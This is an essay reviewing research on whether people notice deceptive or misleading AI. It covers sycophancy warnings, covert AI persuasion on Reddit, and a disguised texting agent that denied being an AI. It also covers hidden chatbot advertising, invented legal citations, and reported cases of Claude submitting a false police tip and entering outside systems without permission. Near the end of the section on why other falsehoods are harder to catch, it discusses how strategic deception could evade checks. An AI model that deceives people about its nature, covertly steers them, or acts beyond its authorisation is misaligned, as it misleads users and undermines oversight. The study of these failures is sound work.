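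Even when a warning changes what people think of a chatbot, it may not change the chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". These people trusted it slightly less and thought it slightly less objective, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. They were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A longer banner, which added that such chatbots harm relationships and well-being, was no more effective.

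The title claims slightly more than the data support. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, which is as large as the effects on trust. Still, any benefit was small, and nothing suggests it came close to the halving in the two political experiments.

A possible explanation is that people can resist an argument more easily than help or agreement. Someone who knows that a chatbot has a side can discount its points and think of replies, as participants in the UK experiment reported doing. A suggested half-sentence doesn't feel like an argument and may shape people's thinking before they have a view to defend. Flattery supports a view they already hold and want to keep. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their banners left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and they suspect some of the influence works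 through those feelings. No experiment has yet tested the same warning with all three kinds of chatbot, so differences in wording, topic or outcome measure could also be responsible.

### How the effect differs between media

Of these experiments, only those by Groh and colleagues allow a comparison between media using the same speeches and the same question. For video, asking about authenticity raised the hit rate from 32% to 72%. Unprompted readers of transcripts, by contrast, suspected only 7.3% of the fabricated speeches and 4.8% of the real ones. That difference could be chance. If it is real, it gives a d′ of about 0.2, the usual figure for human lies. At that d′, someone who doubts 5% of honest messages would doubt 7% of deceptive ones, which is very close to the 7.3% observed.

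Prompted readers of transcripts were 57% or 58% accurate, depending on the experiment. If they called about half of the fabricated speeches fake, they must also have called about 35% of the real ones fake. On that assumption, the prompt made readers about seven times as likely to call a speech fake, whether it was fabricated or real. Without a prompt, listeners suspected 13.0% of the fake audio recordings and 8.6% of the real ones.

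Unprompted suspicion therefore depends heavily on the medium, while people who are asked directly reach a fairly high hit rate in every medium. So laboratory hit rates overstate unprompted detection most for text, which gives people the fewest triggers and accounts for most chatbot output. However, a writer wrote the fabricated speeches for the experiment, and readers could judge them only by whether they sounded like something Trump or Biden would say. A chatbot's answer can conflict with things the reader knows, as the answers about Napoleon did, and readers might then notice more than 7% of the falsehoods without a prompt.

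## How often do unwarned people suspect a deceptive AI?

Without a warning, a person can fail to notice that the speaker is an AI, that a particular claim is false, or that the system is steering them towards somebody else's goal. Noticing one doesn't mean noticing the others. A shopper may know they are talking to a chatbot but not realise that a seller has paid for its recommendations. A Reddit user may reject a weak argument without suspecting that an AI wrote it. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, so a low detection rate for one is weak evidence about the others.

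### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known covert test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, anonymous researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling the posters or the moderators.

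According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, the researchers first used a model to predict the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

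The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers discarded those no longer on the forum. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, or roughly three to six times the human rate of about 3%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%. This is lower than the three AI rates in the abstract but still nearly three times the human rate.

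*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive. In 42.9% of them, the AI wrote as someone with a particular identity or experience, such as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A poster who believed one of these stories had failed to notice both that the writer was an AI and that the story was false. The paper reports that forum members never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

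Reddit itself detected some of the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers said they had tried to launch 34 accounts, and that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from the rest of the forum. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others, without saying how many. The 13 active accounts match the number left after subtracting the 21 banned accounts from the original 34. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as confirming that the company detected "many" of the accounts.

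If the researchers' count is right, Reddit banned 62% of the accounts. It may have reacted to how they behaved rather than what they wrote, so this doesn't show that its filters can recognise AI text. But the bans limit what we can infer from the users' silence, because nobody could have raised concerns about comments they couldn't see.

### Why public silence says little about private suspicion

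The researchers counted only what people said in public, on a forum that seems to have discouraged this kind of accusation. In their announcement, the moderators explained that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts they named, which implies that the rule ordinarily would. Members could also report a comment to the moderators, but nobody has published figures on how many did. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, and it doesn't explain how they looked for signs of suspicion.

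Many posters could have been suspicious without saying so publicly, as a rough calculation shows. If none of 478 posters accused an account of being an AI, the true rate of public accusation is probably below about 0.6%. If one in 20 suspicious posters says so publicly, up to about 12% of posters could have been suspicious. If only one in 100 does, the figure could be as high as 60%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

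People elsewhere act on such suspicions without announcing them. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) uses the query logs of Botometer, a tool for checking whether a social media account is automated. Each query may record a doubt that the user never posted. *RealityTest* (2026) includes a collection of Reddit threads about uncertain identities. In one thread, a user of the dating app Bumble complains that a match took them for an AI bot and stopped replying. If the complaint is accurate, the match was wrong. Neither source gives the share of people who become suspicious, because both start with people who already were.

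The lack of open challenges is still some evidence that readers didn't suspect the accounts. The accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and few posters would probably have credited a supposed abuse survivor with changing their mind if they had thought the survivor was a machine. But Alpert and Adams point out that some of the posters may have been bots too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covert AI can take part in a debate without being openly challenged, but we can't infer much from it about what readers were thinking.

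### The ethical objections and the paper's withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators mainly objected that the researchers had manipulated people who had never agreed to take part, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. They also complained that the ethics committee had approved values-based arguments, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt used to profile posters, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the posters had given informed consent.

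In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, research director at a Cornell University laboratory, asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people.

The researchers replied that people had to be unaware for the results to be realistic, since volunteers in a consent-based study know that someone may be trying to persuade them. This is a fair criticism of studies that warn participants, but it doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't ask the moderators, who had helped other research teams. They probably didn't ask because the moderators would have refused, as the moderators later confirmed.

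The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The committee formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee now plans to coordinate with online communities before such studies, so researchers at Zurich are unlikely to repeat this one in secret.

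### A week of texting with a disguised AI

A smaller experiment did ask people what they had noticed. Romance-investment scammers befriend a target by text, often for months, before suggesting a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated the befriending stage with volunteers who thought the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had an invented biography, typed with artificial delays and deliberate typos, and was instructed not to reveal that it was an AI.

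Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human, although the two partners recommended different apps. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. When the researchers then revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which.

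The same people with the same conversations went from 5% to 91%. With so few participants, both figures are imprecise (the first could be as high as 23% and the second as low as 71%), but the gap is too large to be chance. The researchers attribute the gap to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it. That may explain why the signs *felt* obvious afterwards, but not why participants chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 right answers. They had evidence that a partner was an AI but hadn't drawn that conclusion.

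However, the final question was easy because participants could compare two week-long conversations, knowing that exactly one was with an AI. Someone warned only that online friends are sometimes AIs would have had to judge each partner separately, and might have accused the human as well. The 91% is therefore not a good estimate of how well people would detect an AI after an ordinary warning.

The WhatsApp experiment tested whether people could spot an AI, whereas players in *RogueAI* had to work out which of two chatbots was deceptive. On the standard conversion, d′ is about 1.9 for spotting the AI and 0.23 for spotting the deceptive chatbot. People may be able to recognize an AI from its writing without being able to tell whether it is honest.

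During the week, some participants briefly wondered whether their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and was reassured when the partner said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." This fits Levine's account of suspicion, in which people go back to believing when they find too little evidence for a doubt. A study would overstate how many people caught the AI if it counted every doubt as a detection, though it would miss these doubts if it recorded only final conclusions.

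Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI was a poor test. The researchers put five such questions or challenges to three models, 20 times each, and no model admitted to being an AI. Greenberg reports that, among newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when told that deceiving people was unethical, but Claude never did when simply asked if it was a bot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did at all.

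Participants also could not call their partners or use video to find out whether they were human, and the week-long experiment was short compared with a real scam. Ten people dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Some may have lost interest because they found the AI partner unconvincing, though the researchers saw no sign that the withdrawals were related to the study itself.

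### Cicero's opponents

People can be on guard against lies and still not wonder whether the speaker is human. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and often break them, so they have good reason to doubt each other's promises. In 2022, Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league, where it negotiated by text with 82 people. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that no message sent during a game indicated that a player thought Cicero was an AI. In a chat after a game, one player suggested that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

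One in 82 is about 1%, but this again includes only people who voiced a suspicion. Negotiation rounds lasted five minutes, which left players little time to think about anything except the game. Even so, the result suggests that people are suspicious of specific things rather than of deception in general. A player can worry that an ally will attack without wondering whether the ally is an AI, so being generally wary may not help against an unfamiliar kind of deception.

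### False answers from a known chatbot

People who know they are using a chatbot can still miss that its answer is wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave people reasoning and knowledge questions and let them consult ChatGPT. More than half did, and they tended to accept its answers even when they were wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants accepted 80% of the incorrect AI answers and were more confident than people who worked without AI.

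They therefore rejected about 20% of the wrong answers. Rejection is an imperfect measure of suspicion, because someone who had already solved a problem could reject a wrong answer without questioning the chatbot's reliability, and someone who doubted an answer might accept it because they had no better one. The figure is close to the 25% that Nahar and colleagues found for subtle fabrications without a warning tag. In both cases, people who didn't know the subject may have found the errors hard to spot, so inattention may not be the main reason people missed them.

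### Hidden advertising

Steering is harder to notice than a false answer, because each statement in a sales pitch can be true. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent eBook readers chose a book to receive, some using a search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

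| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Promoting chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

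The researchers afterwards asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score is therefore lower than the share of participants who noticed any bias or promotion, which was 22.3% for the openly promoting chatbot and 14.6% for the one that hid its intent.

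These figures come close to measuring the suspicion bottleneck directly. With the openly promoting chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they then named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. People who noticed the promotion usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, so most of the failure came from not noticing bias at all. The two steps aren't separate, though. Some people probably became suspicious because the chatbot kept praising a particular book, so those who noticed nothing might not have identified the sponsored books nearly as well if someone had made them suspicious.

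Even 22.3% is probably too high for unprompted suspicion, since asking people about bias encourages them to reconsider what they saw. The published scores also imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Treating that 10% as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 for open promotion and 0.25 for hidden promotion. The comparison is rough because the neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first, so it wasn't an honest control.

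Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search engine. A seller can therefore accept fewer sales in exchange for a lower risk of exposure. The warning and labels raised the detection score, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that some people who saw the labels did not think of sponsorship as bias. If so, the detection score of 35.1% understates how many knew about the sponsorship.

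In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or writing a letter. For about 120 of them, the chatbot worked product recommendations into its answers, and roughly half of this group also saw a version with a disclosure label. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant noticed the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people who had the label didn't notice it.

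The chat logs measure suspicion without relying on a survey. About 18 participants, or roughly 15% of those who saw ads, asked the chatbot about the advertising while using it. This is a minimum, since others may have noticed and carried on with the task. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it answered no.

### Whether people presume honesty from a chatbot

The table shows what each study measured. Some researchers waited for participants to voice suspicion and others asked them about it, so the figures are not directly comparable.

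| Deceptive or mistaken AI | What people could miss | Sample | How many noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich's Reddit accounts | That the speaker was an AI | 478 posts | Nobody in public, according to the researchers |
| The texting partner in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | That the speaker was an AI | 22 people | 1 unaided |
| Meta's Cicero | That the speaker was an AI | 82 people | 1 in public, after a game |
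| ChatGPT in Shaw and Nave's experiments | That an answer was false | Several experiments | People rejected about 20% of wrong answers |
| The bookselling chatbot of Salvi and colleagues | That it was steering them | 2,012 people in five groups | 22% when asked, or 15% if it hid its intent |
| The advertising chatbot of Tang and colleagues | That it was steering them | 179 people, about 120 of whom saw ads | About 15% asked it about the ads |

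Reddit users, WhatsApp volunteers and Diplomacy players all believed they were dealing with a person. Their lack of suspicion is evidence that people assume whoever writes to them is human, and it fits truth-default theory as applied to human speakers. It has little bearing on how much people trust something they know is a chatbot.

The studies of known chatbots suggest that people presume chatbots are honest. Tang and colleagues found that 67% of participants generally trusted the chatbot, and some mistook its advertising links for references to credible sources. People rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible than its answers without ads. In the bookselling experiment, more than three-quarters of unwarned people who used a promoting chatbot reported no bias, even when the researchers asked about it.

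But Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbot with a search engine, not with a human who had the same hidden aim. People might doubt a bookseller on commission more, because a salesperson has an obvious motive, or they might miss the steering just as often. Some people may also not have reported bias because they didn't mind it. In the groups whose chatbot promoted books, the share of participants who preferred their chosen book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

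The trust may also depend on what people are used to. Of Tang and colleagues' 179 participants, 173 had already used ChatGPT, which didn't carry advertising at the time. One participant who spotted the ads at once found them obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". If ads in chatbots become common, users will know to suspect a commercial motive, but the ads will no longer stand out as unusual. Suspicion could therefore become more or less common, so present rates may be a poor guide to later ones.

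## How misleading AI output is caught in ordinary use

Covert experiments usually end with the conversation, so they miss whatever people discover afterwards. The view that laboratory rates are too low depends on people making these later discoveries often enough. How often they do depends on who checks AI output in ordinary use, what they check it against and how long it takes them.

The best-documented incidents are either errors, as when a chatbot invents a court case, or actions nobody asked for, as when an AI agent submits a form it should have left alone. Although both can give someone a false belief, neither is evidence of strategic deception, in which a system selects a falsehood because it will mislead. How often people catch errors and unrequested actions is therefore only a rough guide to how often they would catch a system that was hiding something.

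### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which chatbots sometimes make up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a public database of such incidents in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

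In every such case, the person who used the AI system missed the falsehood and somebody else caught it. Many of these users had no legal training. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), about 60% of those in the American cases were representing themselves, but the rest were lawyers.

The opposing side has the next chance to notice fake citations, and then the judge. Both did so in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. When challenged, the two lawyers who had filed the citations at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The challenge gave the lawyers strong reason to be suspicious, but it did little good while they relied on ChatGPT, which had misled them.

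In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and did not check the results. WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more fabrications. The opposing lawyers had a professional reason to read the briefs closely, but they noticed nothing, and the court had to discover the fabrications itself. It complained of spending "excessive time" on an otherwise straightforward appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty*. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It also refused to award the other side its legal costs because that side's counsel had neither detected the fakes nor reported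 them, as LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) explains.

A federal appeals court described a similar failure in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that a lawyer copied citations from an earlier brief without checking them, and so cited cases that did not exist. The opposing lawyers did not notice either. If the fake citations were already in the earlier brief, as the copying suggests, its readers probably missed them too.

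Judges preparing for oral argument in a New York appeal noticed that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* adds that ten more citations misrepresented the law. One judge asked the other side's lawyer why he hadn't raised any of this.

These three cases probably make opposing counsel seem worse at catching fake citations than they are, because a court has more reason to comment when the other side misses one. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often point out fake cases and that judges sometimes discover them, but it gives no proportions.

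The way courts found the fake citations fits the view that evidence can expose deception even when no one suspects it. Judges and their clerks routinely look up cited cases, so they can discover an invented one without first doubting the lawyer. But they often read a brief only after the other side has spent time and money answering it.

### Why a paid opponent may not look

Opposing lawyers have an interest in discrediting a brief, but checking its citations costs their client money. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support uncontroversial side points, so the other side has little reason to track them down. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer must then examine each apparent error, make sure it isn't a typing mistake and write up the result.

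Lawyers in this position would lose too much time by checking every citation, just as the chatbot user would by doubting every answer. If nearly all citations are real, checking them usually finds nothing. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that judges are increasingly admonishing lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations, and that in at least two cases they refused fees or other relief. This should lead opposing lawyers to check more often, which would raise the number of recorded cases even if lawyers filed no more fakes than before.

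Judges sometimes miss AI errors too. Two American judges published rulings that contained such errors, and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticised the judges.

Fake material can also enter the sources people use for checking. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his own opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both copied in its text and linked its citations to other fake cases. They corrected this within days, and only one other court has since cited the fake decision, as a warning.

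### The missing denominator

Charlotin's database counts some of the falsehoods that people caught, but calculating a catch rate also requires the total number of falsehoods. As UNC Law Library puts it, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and only if the court reported it. The 2,334 cases would imply about 4,700 filings with invented material if courts catch and report half of such filings, or about 47,000 if they catch and report 5%.

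Even the number of known cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases by including suspected ones.

Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many filings contain fakes. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doubts that the problem is a major one: "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but the number of cases would have fallen by the same amount if filings with fakes had doubled while the catch rate dropped from 50% to about 20%.

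The latest quarters are probably incomplete as well. Subtracting the later quarters from the total leaves 1,406 cases from before April 2026. On 17 May, halfway through the second quarter, the database contained only 1,455 cases in total. Charlotin must therefore have added many cases well after they happened, and the third-quarter figure may still rise.

Evidence on whether newer models make fewer citation errors is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Their tests stop in late 2025, so they don't rule out an improvement in 2026.

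The database also can't show how often users catch their own mistakes. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may rely on AI more carelessly, or large firms may have more people to catch a fake before filing. Fakes that a firm removes before filing never reach a court, so no one counts them.

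Scientific papers offer a rare chance to estimate how much misleading AI output there is in total, whether or not anyone catches it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references could not be matched even before language models arrived, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since then as invented. By this method, four large collections of papers gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

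On the preprint server arXiv, which publishes papers before peer review, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, an estimated 85.3% of non-existent references remained in the published version. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of these references would get through both stages.

Some of the fake references that disappeared were probably not caught. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, so they may have rejected those papers for other faults, and authors may have cut a reference while revising without realising it was fake. The true detection rates at these two stages are therefore probably below 21% and 15%. Readers may catch some of the remaining fakes later, and the figures leave out those that authors removed before submitting. Still, although anyone could have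 exposed these fakes with a search, most got through moderation and, in the biology sample, journal publication.

Zhao and colleagues expect less structured fields, including law, to do worse than science at catching misleading AI output. This is doubtful for invented citations in court, because lawyers also have good databases and their filings, unlike scientific papers, face an opponent who is paid to attack them. The concern is more convincing for government reports and clinical notes, which Zhao and colleagues also mention.

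### How often users check answers

Conversation logs give some idea of how often users look for errors themselves. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, used automated classifiers to examine 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. The table shows the three behaviours most relevant to detection, each counted at most once per conversation.

| What the user did | All conversations | Conversations that produced code, a document or similar | Other conversations |
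|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts or claims | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Identified context the AI might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Users gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but they questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking or, more reassuringly, that people may test it elsewhere. Someone who asks for a program will usually run it. A crash would then reveal a mistake even if the user suspected nothing, but nothing would alert them to a wrong total if the program ran smoothly.

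The logs contain only what people typed to Claude, so they don't show searches in another window, conversations with colleagues or silent comparisons with what the user already knew. The 8.7% is therefore better read as a minimum for how often these users checked something. Even if there were two conversations with only a hidden check for every one with a visible check, only about 26% of conversations would include any check.

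Other features of the sample push the figures up. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, and it thinks the users were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI. Users challenged Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they built on or refined earlier answers, but in only 3.2% of those where they did not. People who ask one question and leave may challenge even less, although some may leave to check the answer.

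None of these percentages measures how often people catch errors, because the Index doesn't record which answers were wrong. People could catch more than 8.7% of the errors if they check mainly when an answer looks odd. They could also catch far fewer, since a long conversation contains many claims and a user may check only one.

Surveys can cover checks that logs don't record, but they depend on people's honesty and memory. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how researchers handle references, with 94 valid responses. Among the authors surveyed, 41.5% admitted copying formatted reference entries into their papers without checking them. The sample is small, and the true share could well be higher because some people may not have wanted to admit carelessness. Researchers are also professionally expected to cite accurately, so their habits are a poor guide to those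 of someone asking a chatbot about a holiday.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

When an AI agent acts on a website by itself, there may be no user reading its output. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the form, the model indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, although it had none.

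The police learned where the tip came from when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent it 81 days earlier. The tip had ended up marked as spam, but the police still called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

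The spam label makes it hard to say when anyone caught the tip. The label presumably kept detectives from acting on a false lead, which matters most in a murder investigation, but there is no sign that anyone in Philadelphia worked out that an AI system had written the message. The explanation came from the company running the model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It told the agencies involved but withheld most of their names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't find out how many had already noticed.

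The tip was misleading AI behaviour because it contained a false claim that somebody could have believed. Nobody had specifically requested the tip. The published accounts give no reason to call it strategic deception, since the model was performing a made-up task and misleading the police did not advance any known goal.

A developer can search complete records of what its models did but may still overlook incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had entered outside computer systems without permission during security tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481 million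 transcripts and found no others as serious.

Those incidents were unauthorised actions, and the wider search for them began with traces such as web addresses. A misleading summary leaves no such trace, so a developer could search every transcript it has and still not know which summaries omitted something important.

### Why other falsehoods are harder to catch

An invented court case is unusually easy to expose. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up its name and number, and the result is rarely disputed. The opposing side benefits from finding it, and a judge who finds it may publish the finding. Most misleading AI output has few of these features.

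Even in legal work, subtler errors are harder to check. A reader can expose a fake case with one search, but has to open a real case to find that a quotation is false, and has to read and understand it to find that it doesn't support the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. A lawyer who only checked that the case existed would be falsely reassured.

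*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. The opponent benefits from these arguments, so it has no reason to point them out. The client may lose and never learn that a better argument was available.

Usually nobody is there to argue against private advice or judge it. Suppose a chatbot advises a tenant to accept a rent increase that the law doesn't allow. The tenant pays, and nothing happens afterward to reveal the mistake. If the advice does lead to an obvious loss, the tenant may still blame the landlord or bad luck. Having more time helps people discover a falsehood only if a later event contradicts it.

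Reports and summaries written for a manager fall in between. The source documents usually exist, and a colleague may know them well enough to notice a mistake, but nobody is paid to prove the summary wrong.

Easily exposed errors can also lead people to subtler ones. In the New York appeal, finding three fictitious cases would have given the judges good reason to check the rest of the brief, which misrepresented ten real cases. If models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, judges will lose an obvious reason to look closely. Robert links to a report suggesting that subtler errors may already be replacing fake citations. The number of recorded incidents could then fall even as people caught a smaller share of the remaining errors.

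Strategic deception would probably be even harder to catch. A model that invents a citation by mistake isn't trying to avoid detection, but a system that misled people to advance a goal, and could anticipate their checks, would have reason to avoid claims that a single search could disprove. It could instead leave out a caveat or emphasise the evidence that favoured its goal, while citing only real sources.

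## Do professional overseers do better than ordinary users?

Overseers are better placed than users to catch deception because they know that an AI system may mislead people and are paid to doubt it. Many also have time, activity logs and testing tools that users lack. If they are suspicious of every message, the share of deceptive messages they catch on reading should match the laboratory hit rates, which were about 47% for judges who had only the message and 75% for Blair's judges, who also had background facts.

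To catch a deceptive AI, overseers would have to stay alert through long stretches of harmless work, get the relevant evidence and believe it. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* missed every fabricated quotation, which suggests that even paid reviewers may not stay alert.

### Professional lie-catchers

Experienced police detectives were no more accurate than students at judging honesty in a 2002 study by the psychologists Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin, although many in law enforcement believe that regularly questioning people with good reason to lie makes detectives good at it. Both groups judged recorded interviews in which suspects denied a mock crime. The detectives were more confident than the students and more often took truthful suspects for liars, a tendency the researchers called investigator bias.

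When a suspect denies a crime, a tendency to see lies looks the same as a tendency to see guilt. To separate the two, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions from prison inmates. Each inmate confessed on tape to his own crime and made up a confession to another inmate's crime from a one- or two-sentence description. The researchers played ten confessions, five of them false, to 61 students and 57 investigators. The investigators had worked in law enforcement for almost 11 years on average, and 58% had special training in interviewing or detecting deception. In the table, the lies are the false confessions.

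| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| False confessions judged false (hit rate) | 54% | 33% |
| True confessions judged false (false alarm rate) | 37% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

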